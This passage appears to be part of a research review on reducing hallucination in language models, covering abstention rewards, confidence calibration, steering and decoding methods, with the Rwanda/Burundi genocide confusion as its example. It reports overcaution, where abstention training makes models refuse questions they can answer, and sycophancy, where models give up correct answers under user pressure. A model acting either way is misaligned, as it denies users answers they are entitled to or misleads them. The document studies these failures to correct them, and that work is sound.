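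The reward for abstaining sets how sure the model should be before it answers. If that reward is *a* and the model is right with probability *q*, answering pays when

*q* − (1 − *q*) > *a*, or *q* > (1 + *a*)/2.

The threshold is 50% for *a* = 0 and 75% for *a* = 0.5. Llama with documents became more cautious when Wei and colleagues raised *a* from 0 to 0.5. Its wrong answers fell by 3.6 percentage points, from 19.4% to 15.8%, but its right answers fell by 6.1 points, from 56.6% to 50.5%.

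This problem is worse with an older method, which takes the questions that the model never gets right in 256 attempts, changes their answers to "I don't know" and fine-tunes the model on them along with the other questions. After such training on CRAG, Llama declined to answer 91.3% of the problems in a test of school mathematics and solved 2.4%, down from 83% before the training. The model trained with TruthRL solved 84.6%.

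Training a model to abstain is best suited to facts it never learned. If the model has stored the link between Rwanda and 1994 but splits its probability between two genocides, abstaining prevents the false answer without giving the right one. A false claim that the model learned thoroughly is harder to stop, because the model may assign it a high probability.

### Training models to state their confidence

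A model can instead answer every question and state how likely it is to be right. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with the reward

*R* = *y* − (*c* − *y*)²,

where *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *c* is the stated confidence. Saying "Burundi, 1972" with 95% confidence costs about 0.90 points, but saying it with 20% confidence costs only 0.04. If the answer is right with probability *q*, the average reward works out to

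*q*² − (*c* − *q*)².

The second term is zero only if the stated confidence matches the true probability, so the model gains nothing by overstating or understating its confidence. The first term grows with *q*, so the model should also choose the answer most likely to be right.

The model was trained and tested on questions that came with eight paragraphs, though sometimes the ones it needed had been removed. Ordinary reinforcement learning produced 63.0% right answers and a calibration error (the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy) of 0.37. With the new reward, accuracy was 62.1% and the calibration error only 0.03. The model therefore made about as many false statements, but users or software could much more easily tell which ones to doubt. On six other sets of questions, including SimpleQA and TriviaQA, the calibration error was 0.21, compared with 0.46 after ordinary training,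 so a stated confidence of 90% still wasn't reliable there.

Another approach lets the user set the required accuracy, *t*, in the prompt, and trains the model with the penalties that Kalai and colleagues proposed for benchmarks. An earlier attempt failed because the model behaved the same at every target. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traces this to GRPO, which divides each reward's difference from the group's average by the group's standard deviation. Suppose half of a group's answers are right and half wrong. At a penalty of 1, the rewards are 1 and −1, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. At a penalty of 9, they are 1 and −9, with an average of −4 and a standard deviation of 5. After the division, the training signal is +1 for right answers and −1 for wrong ones in both cases, so the size of the penalty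 no longer affects training.

They removed the division. To keep the largest penalties from dominating, they multiplied all rewards by (1 − *t*)ᵇ and raised *b* gradually from 0 to 1 during training. This scales the rewards for right and wrong answers equally, so the threshold for answering stays at *t*.

In a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters, raising the target from 0.1 to 0.9 increased abstentions from about 19% to 49%, averaged over eight tests. Accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%, still short of the 90% target. Wrong answers fell from roughly 26% to 10% of all questions, and right answers fell from roughly 55% to 41%.

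The tests included mathematics and science, and the method did much worse on obscure facts. On SimpleQA Verified, a 30-billion-parameter model got only 8.3% right when it had to answer. Across all targets, its accuracy fell short of the requested level by an average of 37 percentage points, the same as after ordinary training. It declined more often, so it lost fewer points, but the answers it gave were hardly more reliable. He and colleagues point out that errors on such questions more often come from missing knowledge, so confidence does little to separate right answers from wrong ones. A user who asks for 90% accuracy on the dates of little-known massacres is therefore unlikely to get it.

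### When training to abstain goes too far

Penalties for errors can also make a model refuse questions it can answer. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, trained a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters on a mix of trivia questions it usually got right and usually got wrong. The model had to use its first token either to start an answer or to refuse. On 500 other questions it could answer, its median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten training steps. When the researchers forced it to answer, it was still right 94 to 97% of the time.

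This happens when answering everything loses points on average. Training then lowers the model's general tendency to answer, which affects easy questions too. If *P* is the probability of answering, the training signal for that choice contains the factor

*P*(1 − *P*),

which is 0.25 when *P* is a half but only about 0.008 when *P* is 0.008. A model that almost always refuses rarely produces an answer that could earn a point, so it hardly learns to answer again. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting away from the original model, but that penalty contains the same factor and fades at the same time. A 7-billion-parameter model collapsed too, and recovered only after more than 6,000 steps.

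The collapse did not occur when the researchers removed the reward signal from the hard questions. They had designed the mixture to cause the collapse, so it need not happen in every training run. They suggest that TruthRL avoided it because of its mild penalty and its data, especially where documents made more questions answerable.

Their remedy is to make the model answer every question during training and report its confidence, much as Damani and colleagues do. The developer adds a rule for withholding doubtful answers only when the model is deployed. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) describes a different safeguard for models that search. The reward for abstaining is higher on questions the model seldom gets right, and it falls when the model refuses too often.

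### Interventions that need no training

Some methods change how a finished model chooses its words. One, context-aware decoding, compares the model's probabilities with and without a retrieved passage and favours words that the passage makes more likely. A typical score for a word *w* is

*s*(*w*) = 2 log *p*₊(*w*) − log *p*₋(*w*),

where *p*₊ is its probability with the passage and *p*₋ without it. Take invented numbers. Without the passage, "1972" has a probability of 0.5 and "1994" of 0.4. With a passage about Rwanda, they have 0.3 and 0.6, so "1994" is twice as likely. The score raises this ratio to 5. This helps if the model has the right passage but still leans on a wrong memory. If the passage gives a wrong year, though, the method favours the wrong year just as strongly.

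A related method, DoLa, compares the word probabilities from the last layer with those from an earlier one. Huang cites results for a 33-billion-parameter Llama model on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. DoLa raised the headline score, the share of answers that were both true and informative, from 31.7% to 49.1%. But the share of true answers, which counts empty answers as true, fell from 62.5% to 56.4% because the model gave fewer empty answers and more false ones.

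Huang therefore recommends asking the same questions with and without an intervention and reporting two rates. The repair rate is the share of originally wrong answers that become right, and the harm rate is the share of originally right answers that become wrong. Suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 questions right. An intervention with a repair rate of 20%, about the best that Simhi and colleagues achieved by steering on facts their models had known, would correct 20 answers. A harm rate of just over 2% would cancel that gain. The harm rate matters more when the model is already accurate, and strong models are nearly always right about the country and year of a famous genocide.

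### Steering only when a signal calls for it

A gate can reduce the harm by leaving the activations alone unless a detector responds. Tripathi, Neupane and colleagues (2026), in *Gated Activation Steering for Reducing Sycophancy & Hallucination in Medical Question Answering*, use two gates, one for false claims in the user's message and one for pressure to agree. In simplified form, the steered activations are

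*h*′ = *h* + *α*₁*g*₁*v*₁ + *α*₂*g*₂*v*₂.

The detectors read the user's latest message and set *g*₁ and *g*₂ between 0 and 1. If both are 0, the model runs unchanged.

The test used two models, MedGemma with 4 billion parameters and Gemma 3 with 12 billion, in 600 conversations each. In each conversation, the model received a patient's record, and the user asked a question and then contradicted the record four times, with growing insistence. An answer counted as rescued if the steered model kept giving the right answer for longer than the unsteered one, and as harmed if it stopped giving it sooner.

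| Model | Rescued | Harmed | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma, 4B | 551 | 12 | 37 |
| Gemma 3, 12B | 487 | 48 | 65 |

On ordinary questions, the gate for false claims opened about 4% of the time and the gate for pressure about 2%, and the answers barely changed.

These results are much better than those for steering every answer, but the task was easier because the right answer was in the prompt and the model only had to stick to it. Gated steering could therefore help against false premises and misleading pressure, for example when a model has been given a page about Rwanda and the user insists on Burundi. The experiment gives no reason to think it would help a model recall the right answer without a document.

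A model that resists pressure might also resist a justified correction. Tripathi and colleagues tested this with 100 conversations in which the model's earlier answer was wrong and the user asked it to check the record again. Gemma never rejected the information in the record, and MedGemma rejected it twice. A model that had answered "Burundi, 1972" with no record to check might be harder to correct.

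If someone has added a vector that causes the false answer, the developer can remove that vector and avoid the risk of adding a second one.

### Training the effect of steering into the weights

Steering has to run every time the model answers. CASAL, a method from researchers at Meta and New York University, changes the model once instead. Yang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination reduction with CASAL*, ask the model each question ten times. They count it as known if at least seven answers are right and as unknown if at least seven are wrong, and leave out the rest. From the average activations for the two groups they make a vector *v* that points from known to unknown. The target for each unknown question is

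*h* + *αv*,

which should make the model decline, and for each known question it is *h* − *αv*. They then train part of a single layer to produce these targets by itself, by minimising the squared distance between its output and the target.

On PopQA, a set of questions about entities of varying popularity, the trained model attempted 23.4% of unknown questions, down from 74.4% before training. It refused 19.1% of known questions, barely up from 18.2%, but its accuracy on known questions fell from 91.1% to 84.3%. Accuracy must count only answered questions, because the refusals and right answers before training would otherwise total more than 100%. On that reading, wrong answers rose from about 7% to 13% of known questions, so the method also damaged some recall.

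The effect carried over to new sources. A model trained on TriviaQA questions based on Wikipedia attempted 32.4% of the unknown questions based on other web pages, down from 50.7% before training. The reported drop was even larger on a different dataset, EntityQA, from 50.7% to 11.7%. However, EntityQA's starting values for unknown attempts and known accuracy are identical to those for the TriviaQA web questions, so at least one set may be a copying error.

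CASAL addresses guesses about things the model never learned. It would do little for the running example in a large model, because a question that the model answers correctly nine times out of ten counts as known. Training would then encourage the model to answer it every time, including the one time in ten when the answer is wrong.

Fine-tuning a model on new facts can also make it more willing to state things it doesn't know. Preventative steering aims to prevent this by adding the persona vector for hallucination to the model's activations during fine-tuning. Because the vector already shifts the activations towards hallucination, training changes the parameters less in that direction. Developers leave the vector out when the model is in use.

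"Persona Vectors" describes training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,000 facts about events after its original training data ended, with each fact reworded into 20 short conversations. The model got about 6% of the facts right before this training, since some were easy to guess, and 93% afterwards. But it also scored higher for hallucination on 20 other questions, which it answered ten times each.

Both preventative steering and ordinary steering after training brought this score back to its original level of about 20 out of 100. With preventative steering, the model still got 79% of the new facts right and kept its MMLU score, compared with 37% and a substantially lower MMLU score with ordinary steering. In a follow-up on harmless medical data, which had not made the model hallucinate more, preventative steering lowered the hallucination score to about zero with almost no loss on MMLU. The published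 results don't include how often the model refused questions it could answer, so part of that drop may come from excessive caution.

If a developer fine-tunes a model on an archive about Burundi, preventative steering could keep the model from making up answers about events that the archive doesn't cover. But it might not stop facts about Burundi from interfering with facts about Rwanda. Kaplan and colleagues found this kind of interference, and MMLU is too broad a test to reveal it.

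### Checking a date or a place

Someone who needs the correct country and year is better off starting a new conversation and asking a neutral question, such as "Where and when did the genocide against the Tutsi take place?" A question that already mentions Burundi can mislead the model and distort its search queries.

It helps to turn on search, open the page the answer cites, and check that one passage gives the event, the country and the year together. For important claims, a second source should rest on its own evidence, such as court records or a historian's research, rather than repeat the first page.

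Asking a chat model as a follow-up who the victims were and who was in power can reveal that it has mixed up two events. If the answer is that a Tutsi-controlled army carried out a genocide against the Tutsi, the model has probably combined the events in Burundi in 1972 with those in Rwanda in 1994.

Arguing with a model is a poor way to test its answer, because the model may give up a correct one. In the medical experiment, the smaller model without steering dropped the right answer in 570 of 600 conversations, even though the record in the prompt supported it.

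If search isn't available, the reader can ask the same question several times in separate conversations and look the fact up elsewhere if the answers differ. Identical answers can still be wrong.
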